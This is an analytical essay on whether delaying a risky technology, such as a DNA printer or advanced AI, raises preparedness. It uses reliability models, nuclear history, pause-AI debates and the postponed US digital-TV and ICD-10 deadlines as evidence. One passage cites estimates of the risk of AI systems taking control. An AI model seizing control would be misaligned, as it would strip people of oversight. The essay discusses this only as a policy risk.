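*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now estimates shared failures. The standard method uses records of past failures to calculate the share in which a single cause disabled two components, three, and so on. When motor-driven pumps fail to start, two fail together in about 1.1% of cases. A newer method calculates this share separately for each type of cause, giving 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for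 human error and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or smoke. A second pump is therefore more likely to fail if smoke is known to have stopped the first than if the cause is unknown.

Unpreparedness also has different causes, and r is an average over them. If a country has no vaccine because its one promising candidate failed in a trial, the next decade may well go better, but the outlook is worse if the reason is that nobody would pay for one. Dividing the records by cause leaves fewer cases for each. The nuclear researchers had to combine data from dissimilar components to get enough cases, and they consider the results too uncertain to replace estimates for particular types of component. Records of how societies prepared for new technologies are far sparser.

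The nuclear data also show that shared failures can become less common. Between 1997 and 2001, US plants had five failures a year in which a single cause disabled every component in a group. Between 2017 and 2020, they had one every two years. The counts do not show why the number fell. Failures of all kinds may have become rarer, in which case the fraction of failures that were shared could have stayed about the same.

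The catch-up formula is mathematically closest to a result about software. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) examined having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer. This works best if the teams make independent mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee showed that teams working separately can still make correlated mistakes, because some inputs may be hard for everyone. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this probability is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard.

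Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000. If the failures all come from a difficult 2% of inputs, on each of which half of all programmers make a mistake, two programs fail together on 50 in 10,000. The model of preparedness replaces inputs with possible societies and programs with periods, and θ becomes the chance of failing to prepare. With m at 0.3 and r at 0.5, the probability of failing twice is 0.49 + 0.105, or 59.5%, as before. Failures in the two periods can be correlated simply because both periods occur in a society where preparing is difficult, even if events in the first don't influence the second, just as programmers who never meet can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

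Experiments with real programs support the theory. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how 48 programs written by AI agents performed on a million test cases. If the programs had failed independently, they would have failed together in about 115 cases, but they did so in 429. Even so, most of the programs never failed.

In the most extreme case, when r is 1, a second attempt adds nothing. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on data about satellites. Both used the same list of status codes, whose makers had guessed the codes' meanings from the data. The checks could never disagree about a code, so comparing them could not reveal a wrong guess. Somebody found the errors by reading the catalogue's own page of definitions. A third check with the same list would have missed them too. Similarly, when r is 1,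 another decade helps only if people use it to remove the shared cause.

These cases support the structure of the model but don't show how large r is for a real society. Estimating r would require other evidence, such as how slowly countries' preparedness scores change. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could represent everything that makes programs fail together. The same doubt applies to r for any delay longer than one period, as the example of the blocked societies showed.

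### Ceilings and speeds

So far in the model, preparation either succeeds or fails within a period, and a failed attempt contributes nothing to later ones. But a partly built screening system usually makes a complete one easier to build later. If unfinished work carries over, a shared cause can affect preparedness in two different ways. It may limit how much a society can ever build (a *ceiling*), or only how much it builds each year (a *speed*).

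Suppose a society needs 10 units of preparedness for the DNA printer. Its parliament is slow and its budget is small, so it adds only 0.5 units a year. If the printer arrives in year 15, the society has 7.5 units and is unprepared. Delaying the printer until year 25 gives the society 12.5 units, which is enough, even though its parliament is no faster and its budget is no larger.

Other societies work at different speeds. One that adds one unit a year has 15 units in year 15 and 25 in year 25, so it is ahead of this society at both dates. In general, whoever is ahead in year 15 is still ahead in year 25, so the rankings at the two dates are perfectly correlated. The rankings don't show that all the societies are moving towards the same fixed requirement and that more of them reach it every year.

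Delay can improve preparedness more when societies' rankings are perfectly correlated over time than when their chances are independent each year. Suppose the speeds of possible societies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit a year. To be ready by year 15, a society has to add at least two-thirds of a unit a year, and a third of the societies do. By year 25, 0.4 units a year is enough, so 60% are ready, including 40% of those that were unprepared in year 15. If every society instead had the same fresh chance each year, and a third were ready by year 15, only about 49% would be ready by year 25. The gain is smaller because a society that fails in the fresh-chance model is no closer to being ready the next year, while work that carries over brings slow societies closer to the requirement.

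A ceiling has the opposite effect. A second hypothetical society also has 7.5 units in year 15, but its stock can't rise above 8 because no law lets inspectors into private laboratories. If it closes about 17% of the remaining gap each year, it has about 7.9 units in year 25 and is still unprepared, as it would be even if the printer came in year 100. The lack of a plan might have the same effect. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on proposals to pause AI, accepts that a six-month pause would provide useful extra time, but notes that social and political preparation depends on having some kind of plan.

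In year 15, the slow society and the capped one look equally unprepared, but in year 5 the slow society had 2.5 units and the capped one had nearly 5. Progress that starts well and then levels off suggests a ceiling, while steady progress suggests a low speed. But it can be hard to predict how much further a levelling curve will go. Littlewood and colleagues show a graph of a computer system whose failure rate had dropped steeply and then more slowly, to about one failure in 100 hours of use. If its users needed a rate below one in 200 hours, they could not tell from the graph whether to wait. The rate might fall below that level, or settle above it because engineers were introducing new faults as fast as they removed old ones.

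### What the sceptical conclusion requires

Delay adds almost nothing to preparedness only if three conditions hold. The shared cause must last throughout the delay. It must keep preparedness below the required level, not merely slow its growth. And the required level must not fall to one the society can reach.

An obstacle that lasts for ten years may not last for twenty. Of the 70 societies that were unprepared after the first period, 50 faced an obstacle that was assumed to be permanent. If 20 of these lose the obstacle as the second period begins, perhaps because a frightening outbreak changes the politics, each then has the same 60% chance of becoming prepared as any other capable society, and about 12 succeed. This doubles the number that catch up, from 12 to 24, and so doubles the benefit of the delay. The catch-up probability rises from 17% to 34%, which still leaves most of the 70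 unprepared.

The level of preparedness a society needs can fall even if its own efforts don't change. The capped society with 8 units would be prepared if it needed only 7. The level might fall because of a change in how the technology is made. It may be hard to make hundreds of manufacturers install screening in their DNA printers, but if they all start buying an essential part from the same firm, that firm can build the screening into the part. A government may be able to inspect that firm's factory even if it could never inspect hundreds. The level can also rise if later versions of the machine are easier to misuse.

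All three conditions together would make the gain from delay close to zero. It can be negative if preparedness also decays. Let q be the share of prepared societies that let their preparations lapse during the extra period and don't restore them in time. These are the societies prepared only at the earlier date, and the gain becomes

(1 − m) × m(1 − r) − m × q.

The gain from delay is negative when q, the share of prepared societies that lapse, is greater than (1 − m)(1 − r). With m at 0.3 and no correlation, delay does harm only if more than 70% of the prepared societies lapse. The threshold falls to 35% at r = 0.5 and to 7% at r = 0.9, where so few societies catch up that even a few lapses outweigh them. If 20% lapse, the gain is 4.5 percentage points at r = 0.5 and minus 3.9 at r = 0.9. A sceptic who believes the correlation is very high therefore has some reason to go further and say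 that delay would leave the world less prepared, unless preparations hardly ever lapse.

Knowledge can decay just as equipment can. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of when to pause AI development, assumes that what safety researchers learn from one generation of AI becomes less useful for later ones. An early pause protects more of the development that follows it, but more of the knowledge has faded by the time any particular later model arrives. In this model, delaying the pause is worthwhile only if stronger AI systems would make the research more productive and the early knowledge would otherwise have faded. An early pause can still be the best choice despite this fading. In one example, a pause at the point when AI can do the work of programmers reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later pause reduces it further.

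### What unpreparedness today shows

The sceptic's evidence for a lasting cause is often just that society is unprepared now. This evidence is stronger the longer people have been trying. Software testers face a similar question when a program has run for a short time without failing. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, to be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 emergencies, testers have to see it handle about 4,600 in a row. A short run of failures to prepare likewise proves little about a society. If a society has a 5% chance of becoming prepared in any given year, it has a 40% chance over a decade and would still be unprepared after ten years 60% of the time. It would take 59 years without success to rule out an annual chance of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

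It also matters how hard society tried during those years. Suppose we think society is equally likely to be blocked or capable, and that a capable society has a 60% chance of success if it makes a serious attempt. If a serious attempt fails, the probability that society is blocked rises from 50% to 71%, and another serious attempt has only a 17% chance of success. If the failed attempt was instead so half-hearted that even a capable society had only a 6% chance, the probability of a block rises only to 52%, and a serious attempt afterward still has a 29% chance of success.

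The sceptic can answer that the lack of effort is itself evidence of a block, because if society were capable of preparing, somebody would have made a serious attempt by now. Suppose half of all capable societies would have tried already, but only a tenth of blocked ones. Finding that nobody has tried then raises the probability of a block from 50% to 64%, nearly as much as the failure of a serious attempt would. This answer works only if capable societies would have started by now. If Hanson is right that people should usually wait until a problem takes a definite form, a capable society would also be doing very little about a machine still decades away, so inactivity would be almost no evidence of a block. Inactivity two years before the machine arrives would be much stronger evidence of one.

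## The shared causes and whether they last

Inactivity may signal a lasting block on preparation, but a sceptic also has to say what the block is. The usual candidates are short political horizons, free riding between states, gains that go to a few while the harms fall on many, disagreement among experts, and low public attention. Some of these limit how much preparation can happen, others only slow it, and some last much longer than others.

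### Five proposed causes

A politician who pays for vaccine factories has to find the money before the next election, but the benefit may come long afterwards. Voters may not object if the factories go unfunded. In surveys during the Cold War and since, many Americans and Russians have thought there was a sizeable chance that nuclear war would kill them, yet most did not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues argued that this was because people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, unlike unemployment or inflation, and felt they could do nothing about it.

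A short horizon therefore leads to proximity-driven preparation, which starts only once a danger is near. Governments that look four years ahead have time to install screening, if that takes three years, but not to develop vaccines, if that takes eight. A delay known in advance does not help with the vaccines, because governments would still start only four years before the danger arrives. Short horizons hinder preparation even more when a danger has no date. Nuclear war may be unlikely in any given year, so it never comes visibly closer, and each government can leave it to the next.

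Electoral systems change slowly. Members of the US House of Representatives have faced election every two years since 1789. But governments can hand long-term decisions to agencies whose staff are not elected. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) noted that safety regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful and get little credit if they approve something useful. This can keep them cautious for decades. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. An agency like this could keep a DNA printer off the market for a long time, though it would have less reason to pay for vaccines.

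Free riding, in which states leave others to pay for a public good, mainly affects preparations that depend on other governments, such as inspecting every factory that makes DNA printers. A country has much less reason to neglect its own hospitals. Rabitz argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that cooperation is usually hardest when a technology is new, because the few rich states that own most of it want the benefits without costly rules, while other states want a share of the technology or protection from its risks. As the technology spreads, their interests become more alike. Four countries built the first nuclear power reactors in the 1950s, and 32 countries had working reactors in 2024. Over the same period, states turned many voluntary safety rules into binding treaties.

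This suggests that free riding can weaken, but that this takes decades and happens partly because more countries come to own the technology. A delay that keeps the DNA printer out of every country would not weaken free riding in this way, although poorer countries might use the time to catch up in biology generally. States also sometimes hold back from a technology without any agreement. Grace points out that hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of children, even though she thinks both would make countries more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

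Concentrated gains are an obstacle because the makers of a risky technology keep the profits, while few people will campaign against a small risk shared with eight billion others. Kamminga, cited by Rabitz, blamed weak international nuclear safety rules on the nuclear industry's influence. But industry does not always get its way. Korzekwa reports that safety oversight has raised the cost of building a nuclear plant in the United States about tenfold, and that Italy banned nuclear power. The obstacle grows with sales rather than with time. Rabitz finds no united lobby for synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, because few products are on the market and the companies work in separate fields.

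Disagreement among experts gives officials a reason to wait. *Institutional drift in international biotechnology regulation* identifies insufficient knowledge as a major reason why international rules have not kept up with biotechnology, and recommends larger and more centralised scientific assessments. If that is right, insufficient knowledge slows preparation more than it limits how far preparation can eventually go, since assessments build on one another. Expert opinion can also change quickly. For years climate scientists treated geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, as a forbidden subject. In 2006 the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it, and according to Korzekwa the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. People would disagree about whether this additional work on a risky technology was preparation or the start of the danger.

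Low public attention can end even faster, usually after an accident, but nobody can be sure what the public will then demand. Korzekwa thinks the 1986 Chernobyl disaster was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Governments adopted two international agreements within a year, but these covered reporting accidents and helping afterwards, not preventing them. Memories of a disaster can also last. Opponents of medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers still cite the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left men with syphilis untreated until 1972. Public attention can therefore rise in weeks and affect policy for decades, but a delay without any such event may not change it.

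Whether these obstacles outlast a delay depends partly on how they combine. Suppose each of the five has a 40% chance of ending within ten years, independently of the others. If a society must get rid of all five before it can prepare, the chance of doing so in that time is about 1%. If getting rid of any one is enough, the chance is about 92%. In practice the obstacles are connected, since a frightening accident can alarm voters, persuade doubtful experts and shorten the time politicians think they have, all at once.

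The causes also affect some kinds of preparation more than others. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) complained that people who want to slow AI cannot explain why going slower would lead to better decisions. His one exception was Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in improving human intelligence. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader replied that most advocates want time for technical research, which accumulates over any length of time, whereas institution-building does not. This is a good answer to a sceptic who relies only on politics. But another reader was pessimistic about solving the technical problems even in 100 years, and put his own chance of success at perhaps 25%. A third thought the past ten years of research would be very encouraging if there were no deadline. These two readers were judging roughly the same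 decade of work, so time alone had not settled how much it had achieved.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a society free of these obstacles would find it hard to choose the right moment to act. A technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is hard to change because factories, jobs, habits and laws depend on it. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the British academic David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

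Delaying deployment usually keeps a technology easy to change, because companies and customers have not yet come to depend on it. Whether the delay also makes the harms easier to foresee depends on what people can learn without using the technology. Suppose that five years after the DNA printer arrives, manufacturers and their customers depend on it too much to change it. If regulators understand the danger in year 12, an arrival in year 10 leaves them three years to act. An arrival in year 20 leaves them 13 years, eight of them before anyone has a printer. But if regulators can learn only by watching the printer in use for two years, they have three years in either case.

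A delay that stops research as well as sales can make a technology's risks harder to foresee. People have opposed geoengineering experiments because nobody has shown the technology to be safe, and Korzekwa points out that their opposition is why the evidence is missing. He also thinks engineers learned how to build nuclear plants safely more slowly because fewer were built. A delay that allowed small, contained tests would avoid some of these problems, although testing a dangerous machine can also make it arrive sooner.

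Dependence can also begin before the arrival date. If weaker DNA printers are on sale throughout a 20-year wait, their makers may be powerful by the time a dangerous one is possible. Korzekwa saw a similar difficulty with AI in 2023, because the taboo on geoengineering had worked when that field was young and small, whereas AI already had a large body of research and many people had built careers on it. Delaying a more dangerous version therefore does not always keep the technology easy to control.

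Early rules can also become hard to change. Rabitz argues that governments usually build new rules on old ones, so the weak, voluntary rules they adopt for a new technology shape the binding rules that follow. The nuclear safety treaties of the 1980s and 1990s mostly made existing guidance binding without changing its content much, even after Chernobyl. International rules on synthetic biology are still mostly voluntary. If they develop in the same way, extra years might make them more binding but no more demanding, which would limit how much a delay could improve preparedness. But the argument depends on a judgement that states would have agreed on stricter rules if they had started afresh, and nobody has seen that happen.

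### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a technology that seemed too uncertain to control at first and too established later. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses them to explain how a technology that threatens human survival can come into use and stay in use. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people to treat something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures. When the first bombs were built, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy or even a world government. But President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and defence plans had formed around the weapons, which made them difficult to get rid of.

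On this account, nuclear weapons were also attractive because they seemed to make major wars rarer, though a war that did happen would be much more destructive. Each generation can find this trade-off attractive because the people who accept it get most of the benefit, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born. Each successive government can decide to rely on deterrence for another ten years if it will probably hold that long, even if it is almost certain to fail eventually.

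*International Control of Powerful Technology*, which reviews efforts to control atomic energy from 1944 to 1951, finds that even radical schemes can win broad support. Those efforts failed, which leaves open whether the world would have been better prepared for a later bomb. If the first test had come in 1955 instead of 1945, scientists would have had ten more years to make their case. But disagreement continued even after two bombs had destroyed cities, so another decade of theoretical warnings might not have persuaded Stalin.

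The failure of states to bring nuclear weapons under control over about 80 years is poor evidence about a delay before arrival, because the weapons existed throughout. Disagreement blocked control at first, and the arsenals built in the meantime helped to block it afterwards. The early failure therefore helped cause the later one, whereas in the model of correlated preparedness a lasting feature of society causes both. Postponing the first bomb would also have postponed the arsenals, so the long failure to abolish them does not show that a delay would have achieved nothing.

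### The preparedness paradox

Successful preparation can lose support because it looks unnecessary, a problem known as the *preparedness paradox*. If screening stops every attempt to print a dangerous virus, voters see the cost of screening and no attacks, just as they would if nobody had ever wanted to make such a virus.

Suppose an official thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, the chance of an attack each year is 20% without screening and 1% with it. After ten years of screening and no attacks, the official should still put the probability that the danger is real at about 47%, since screening would probably have prevented any attack even if the danger were real. Someone who forgets about the screening and uses the 20% figure will put that probability at about 10%, and may well vote to close the programme.

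A long delay can make this mistake more likely. Nobody can use the printer to cause the harm before the arrival date, so quiet years until then are no evidence about how dangerous the printer will be, but they may still make inspectors and vaccine stocks look like a waste of money. In the model this raises *q*, the share of prepared societies that let their preparations lapse. The problem is smaller for safeguards that need little further spending, such as screening built into the printer.

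The paradox affects some kinds of caution more than others. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about 30 years, and many rules on nuclear power have lasted longer. In both cases a regulator would take the blame if it relaxed the rules and something went wrong. A ban also requires very little government spending, because most of the burden falls on companies and patients. But nobody is likely to blame a finance minister personally for closing a vaccine factory 15 years before it might have been useful. Expensive preparations are therefore more likely than bans to lapse during a long wait.

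### Late arrival and imposed delay

Comparing futures in which a technology arrives at different dates can give a misleading estimate of the effect of a delay, because futures with a late arrival usually differ in other ways too. Suppose that in half of all possible futures, the technology is easy to develop and arrives suddenly in year 10, and society is prepared in 30% of those futures. In the other half, it is difficult to develop and arrives gradually in year 20, and society is prepared in 60%. Preparedness is 30 percentage points higher in the futures with later arrival. But if governments hold back the easy technology until year 20, it will still arrive suddenly. If the extra decade raises preparedness in those futures only from 30% to 40%, the delay adds 10 points, and the other 20 points of the gap come from differences in the technology.

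Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI systems can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its authors, who describe it as a rough research note, think the risk of AI taking control is probably lower at the later dates. They give several reasons to expect better preparation, but not all of these apply to a delay that governments impose.

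| Reason for expecting better preparation later | Effect of a government imposing the delay |
|---|---|
| AI improves more slowly once AI systems do the research | Mostly lost, because a rule does not make AI harder to improve |
| Other fields, such as cybersecurity and philosophy, make 8 to 18 more years of progress | Kept, unless the delay slows those fields too |
| More researchers and money go into safety | Partly kept, though a pause might reduce interest and the value of investments in AI companies |
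| Governments and firms gain experience with existing AI | Kept if they can go on using existing systems |
| Institutions learn about the danger and spend more on it | Uncertain, because people may learn less without new systems to alarm them |

Slower progress after automation, the reason in the first row, would give institutions more warning and more chance to use AI systems for safety work. But Forethought expects it partly because whatever makes AI hard to develop would also slow its later improvement. If AI is easy to develop, a treaty that delays it by eight years would not make it harder, so progress afterward would not be slower for that reason. One author puts the risk of a coup in the United States, if that country dominates AI, at 22% if AI arrives in 2027, 10% if it arrives in 2035 and 7% if it arrives in 2045. Part of this fall comes from slower progress, so an imposed delay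 would probably reduce the risk by less.

Other things may get worse with time in either case. Forethought also estimates how good the future would be if AI did not take control. Its two authors rate a 2035 arrival 29% and 54% higher than a 2027 one, but they also rate it well above a 2045 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their estimates are too uncertain to determine how long a delay should be, but they did not assume that later is always better.

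Nick Beckstead, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, guessed that adequate preparation was more likely if advanced AI arrived much later. He listed this among the limitations of a numerical model of AI and other extinction risks, and did not give a mechanism. He also thought that further preparation might bring such small returns that an earlier arrival would hardly reduce preparedness. His guess compares scenarios with early and late arrival, so even if it is right, it may overstate what a deliberate delay would achieve.

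### Accidental and chosen delay

A society's choice to delay a technology is some evidence that it can use the delay to catch up. In the earlier example, 50 of the 70 unprepared societies were blocked from ever catching up, and the other 20 were capable of it, each with a 60% chance. An accident, such as an unexpected difficulty in the chemistry of DNA printing, delays all 70 alike, and 12 of them (17%) catch up. Suppose instead that only half of the capable societies and a tenth of the blocked ones can agree on a delay. Then 15 societies choose to delay, ten of them capable, and six of the 15 (40%) catch up.

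The decision to delay helps to show which of these societies could use the extra time, but it does not make any of them more capable. Someone deciding whether to support a proposed delay should therefore be cautious about judging it by what the average unprepared society would do with the time, because a society that can adopt the proposal is probably not average. The evidence is weaker if a foreign supplier or a powerful neighbour imposed the delay, since the society may have had no part in choosing it.

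People may also fail to notice an accidental delay. Alexander Fleming saw what mould did to bacteria in 1928, but as Grace notes, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Nobody planned those 11 years as time to prepare for antibiotics. A chosen delay at least has a stated purpose, and its supporters can ask what the government is doing with the time.

But a society that can stop a technology may not be able to prepare for it. Korzekwa drew on his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's three case studies of valuable technologies that societies had forgone or slowed. Geoengineering might cost $1–10 billion a year and save $1–10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers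 with the covid virus might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until after companies had tested several vaccines and won approval for them.

These cases are evidence against the view that people always give in to economic temptation, and so against the claim that commercial interests set a fixed limit on restraint. They are weaker evidence about preparation. In the covid case, caution may have slowed the response to a pandemic. With geoengineering, it has left people knowing less about a technology that some government may use in an emergency. Korzekwa doubts how strong the temptation was, because it is often unclear who would have received the money. Pfizer, for example, might have gained little by selling its vaccine two months earlier, whereas a company selling DNA printers would receive its profits directly. Heninger looked for cases of restraint,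 so his examples show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds.

### Whether agreeing on a pause builds institutions

Some campaigners think the effort to agree on a pause would itself produce much of the preparation. In the LessWrong discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay, someone who hosts meetings for new members of the campaign group PauseAI said an international treaty would require ways to monitor and enforce it, governments that believed in it, and voters who understood AI and could make themselves heard over the industry's lobbyists. The host thought that a society with all this would be better placed to deal with AI whatever happened next, and that the coordination was the real value of a pause.

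If this is right, the benefit comes mainly from reaching the agreement, and most of it exists before the delay begins. A chip shortage that stopped AI development for as long would not produce the same benefit. The argument also applies only to some kinds of preparation. Inspectors who enforced a pause on DNA printers could later check that every machine had working screening, and a court that had punished violations could keep doing so, but neither would have developed a vaccine.

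One reply is that political support can run out. If ministers spend years negotiating a pause and making concessions to its opponents, they may have little influence left to secure safety standards or hospital funding. The dispute may also make the subject partisan, so that one side opposes even cheap safeguards. Still, some controls on nuclear power have survived for half a century, which suggests that support can last. But much of that support was for having fewer reactors and did not always extend to building safer ones.

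Landau-Taylor expects that a US government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military use, as it has done with other powerful technologies over the past hundred years. A campaign could then win the government's attention but lead to an arms programme. A reader of the essay replied that the same attention could do far more for safety than for AI development, because safety spending was about $0.1 billion and development spending about $200 billion. An extra $10 billion would multiply safety spending by about 100 but raise development spending by only 5%. However, the reply assumes that a worried government would spend the money on safety, which Landau-Taylor doubts.

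## Evidence from postponed deadlines

Governments sometimes postpone a change that many people have to prepare for because too few are ready. These postponements come closest to a direct test of delay, because somebody has often counted how many people were ready before the old deadline and again before the new one. The deadline corresponds to the date a risky technology arrives. Two American cases with good counts had very different results.

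### Digital television

Full-power television stations in the United States were due to stop broadcasting analogue signals on 17 February 2009. A household with an old set and an aerial would then lose its channels unless it bought a digital set, subscribed to cable or satellite, or attached a converter box costing $40 to $70. Six days before the deadline, President Obama signed a law that postponed it to 12 June.

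The Nielsen Company, which measures television audiences, called a household "completely unready" if none of its sets could receive digital television. According to Next TV's *3.6 Million Homes Still 'Completely Unready' For DTV Transition*, Nielsen's field staff collected the figures in more than 35,000 sample homes, so the count did not depend on how ready people thought they were. *The Digital Television Switch*, by Nielsen executive Erichson (2009), puts the unready share at 10.5% in January 2008 and 2.2% at the switch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* lists the readings in between, including 4.4% on 15 February. Assuming that few households went from ready to unready, about half of those unready just before the old date were ready by the new one, which is a catch-up probability of about 50% in the model.

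The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in charge of the converter boxes, made a larger claim. Its press release *The National Switch to Digital Television is Today* (2009) said that the delay and the money that came with it had cut the number of unready households from 6.5 million to 2.8 million. But the first figure dates from January. By 18 February the number had fallen to a little over 5 million, according to a Nielsen count cited by GAO, the congressional audit office. Well over a million households had therefore got ready before the original deadline.

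The speed of preparation also changed as the deadline moved.

| Period in 2009 | Unready share at start and end | Fall per week, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 February | 5.1% to 4.4% | 0.35 |
| 15 February to 15 March | 4.4% to 3.6% | 0.20 |
| 15 March to 7 June | 3.6% to 2.5% | 0.09 |
| 7 to 12 June | 2.5% to 2.2% | about 0.4 |
| About a month after the switch | 2.2% to 1.3% | about 0.2 |

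Households got ready quickly when the switch was days away, slowly in the spring, and quickly again in June. They seem to have prepared in response to a close deadline. If preparation had slowed in the spring because the remaining households were the hardest to reach, it should not have sped up again in June. The delay still helped, because a household that had bought a converter box in February still had it in June, and the second deadline produced a second rush.

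Funding for the transition also increased during the delay. NTIA offered each household up to two $40 coupons towards converter boxes, and on 4 January the programme reached its $1.34 billion limit. New requests went on a waiting list, and NTIA could fill them only when somebody else's coupon expired unused. *Testimony of Acting Assistant Secretary Gomez on the Digital Television Transition* reports that the list peaked at 4.2 million coupons in early March. The economic stimulus law, which Obama signed on the day of the original switch, added $650 million, including at least $490 million for 12.25 million more coupons and up to $90 million for helping people who had trouble preparing. NTIA cleared the list by 21 March, let people replace expired coupons, and began sending all coupons by first-class mail, which it expected to cut delivery from 21 working days to nine.

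It is therefore hard to say how much the extra time achieved by itself. The outgoing commerce secretary, Carlos Gutierrez, had opposed the delay and asked Congress on 14 January for $250 million in new spending authority instead. Once the stimulus money was approved, NTIA took 32 days to clear the waiting list. At that speed, his plan would have cleared it about two days before the original switch, too late for many people to receive a coupon and buy a box. But four more months without money would have left millions of people waiting for other people's coupons to expire. The extra time and the money probably achieved more together than either would have alone.

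The delay was also incomplete, because the law let stations switch early and 417 did so on 17 February. Together with the 220 that had already switched, they made up about a third of all stations. Some households may have got ready that spring because they had already lost a channel. Officials also learned from the early switches what problems to expect. Nearly a third of the calls to the government's helpline on 18 February concerned reception and other technical problems, and in March regulators made stations tell viewers about aerials and rescanning for channels. The share of households that were unready fell at every reading after the date changed, although opponents had warned that a new date would confuse the public.

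### Medical codes

American doctors and hospitals put a code for each diagnosis on the claims they send to insurers. In January 2009 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told them to move from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases to the much more detailed tenth, ICD-10, by 1 October 2013. In 2012 it postponed the change to October 2014. HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2014) gives three reasons: trouble with an earlier change to electronic claims, complaints from doctors and hospitals that other new rules were stretching their resources, and surveys showing that the industry was not ready. In April 2014, six months before the new date, Congress forbade the change before October 2015.

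The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), a nonprofit industry body, surveyed readiness 11 times between 2009 and 2015. Its samples were much weaker than Nielsen's. WEDI invited people through its newsletter, mailing list and partner organisations, and warned that those who answered tended to be better prepared than the rest of the industry. Different people also answered each time, so small changes between surveys mean little.

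After the first postponement, much of the work was delayed too. Health Data Management's *ICD-10 Readiness Survey Results* reported that in February 2013, about two-thirds of software vendors planned to start trials of their products by the end of that year. A year earlier, a similar share had planned to start by the end of 2012. A fifth said their products were ready, the same share as before. Half of the vendors said they had delayed major projects because of the postponement. Among providers, meaning doctors, clinics and hospitals, a third had delayed their plans by more than six months, though about 40% reported no delay.

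Preparation sped up once the government confirmed that the October 2014 date would stand. In February 2013, only a sixth of providers had finished an impact assessment, which lists the systems and staff the change will affect. Health Data Management's *Survey Shows Lack of Sufficient Progress on ICD-10* reported that about half had finished one by that autumn, and that about 60% expected to be testing claims with outside partners by mid-2014.

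Then Congress moved the date again. Health IT Answers' *New Report Indicates ICD-10 Delay Has Hurt Provider Readiness* describes the survey of August 2014, in which the share of providers with a finished assessment was still 50% and only 35% had begun outside testing. The date had changed only four months earlier, so some of the stall may have begun before the delay. But two-thirds of providers said they had slowed or paused work because of the postponement, as Fierce Healthcare's *ICD-10 struggles continue to plague providers* reported. Over the same period, the share of insurers doing outside tests rose from less than a quarter to half, so the delay stalled some organisations but not others.

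In February 2015, Electronic Health Reporter's *WEDI Survey Suggests Mixed Industry ICD-10 Readiness* (2015) put the share of providers doing outside tests at 25%. Part of the fall since August may reflect who answered, because the sample had more than doubled. The more informative result is that over half of all responses listed uncertainty about further delays as a main obstacle. A provider that expects another postponement saves money by waiting, and providers had good reason to expect one. At a 2012 hearing, witnesses had told NCVHS, a federal advisory committee, that there must be no more delays. Congress imposed one anyway, and the committee then asked in *ICD-10 Delay* (2014) for October 2015 to be the "last and final date".

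HHS chose October 2015, the earliest date Congress allowed, because it thought a longer wait would slow or even stop the work, and might make the new software obsolete before anyone used it, so that organisations would have to start again. HHS estimated that even the one-year delay cost the industry $1.1–6.8 billion, partly because organisations that had already set up their systems for the new codes had to change them back for a year.

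As the date approached, large organisations got much further with their preparations than small ones. In June 2015, nearly 90% of hospitals said they were ready or would be by October, compared with fewer than half of physician practices, according to Health IT Answers' *WEDI ICD-10 Survey Results*. Almost a quarter of the practices said they would not be ready.

The change then went smoothly. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, denied 10.1% of the claims it processed between 1 and 27 October 2015, compared with a usual 10%, according to CMS's *ICD-10 Transition Moves Forward*. At a large private company that passes claims from doctors to insurers, rejections jumped early in October, but Health Data Management's *New ICD-10 Metrics Released* reported that insurers' rejections had dropped below their usual level by the end of the month.

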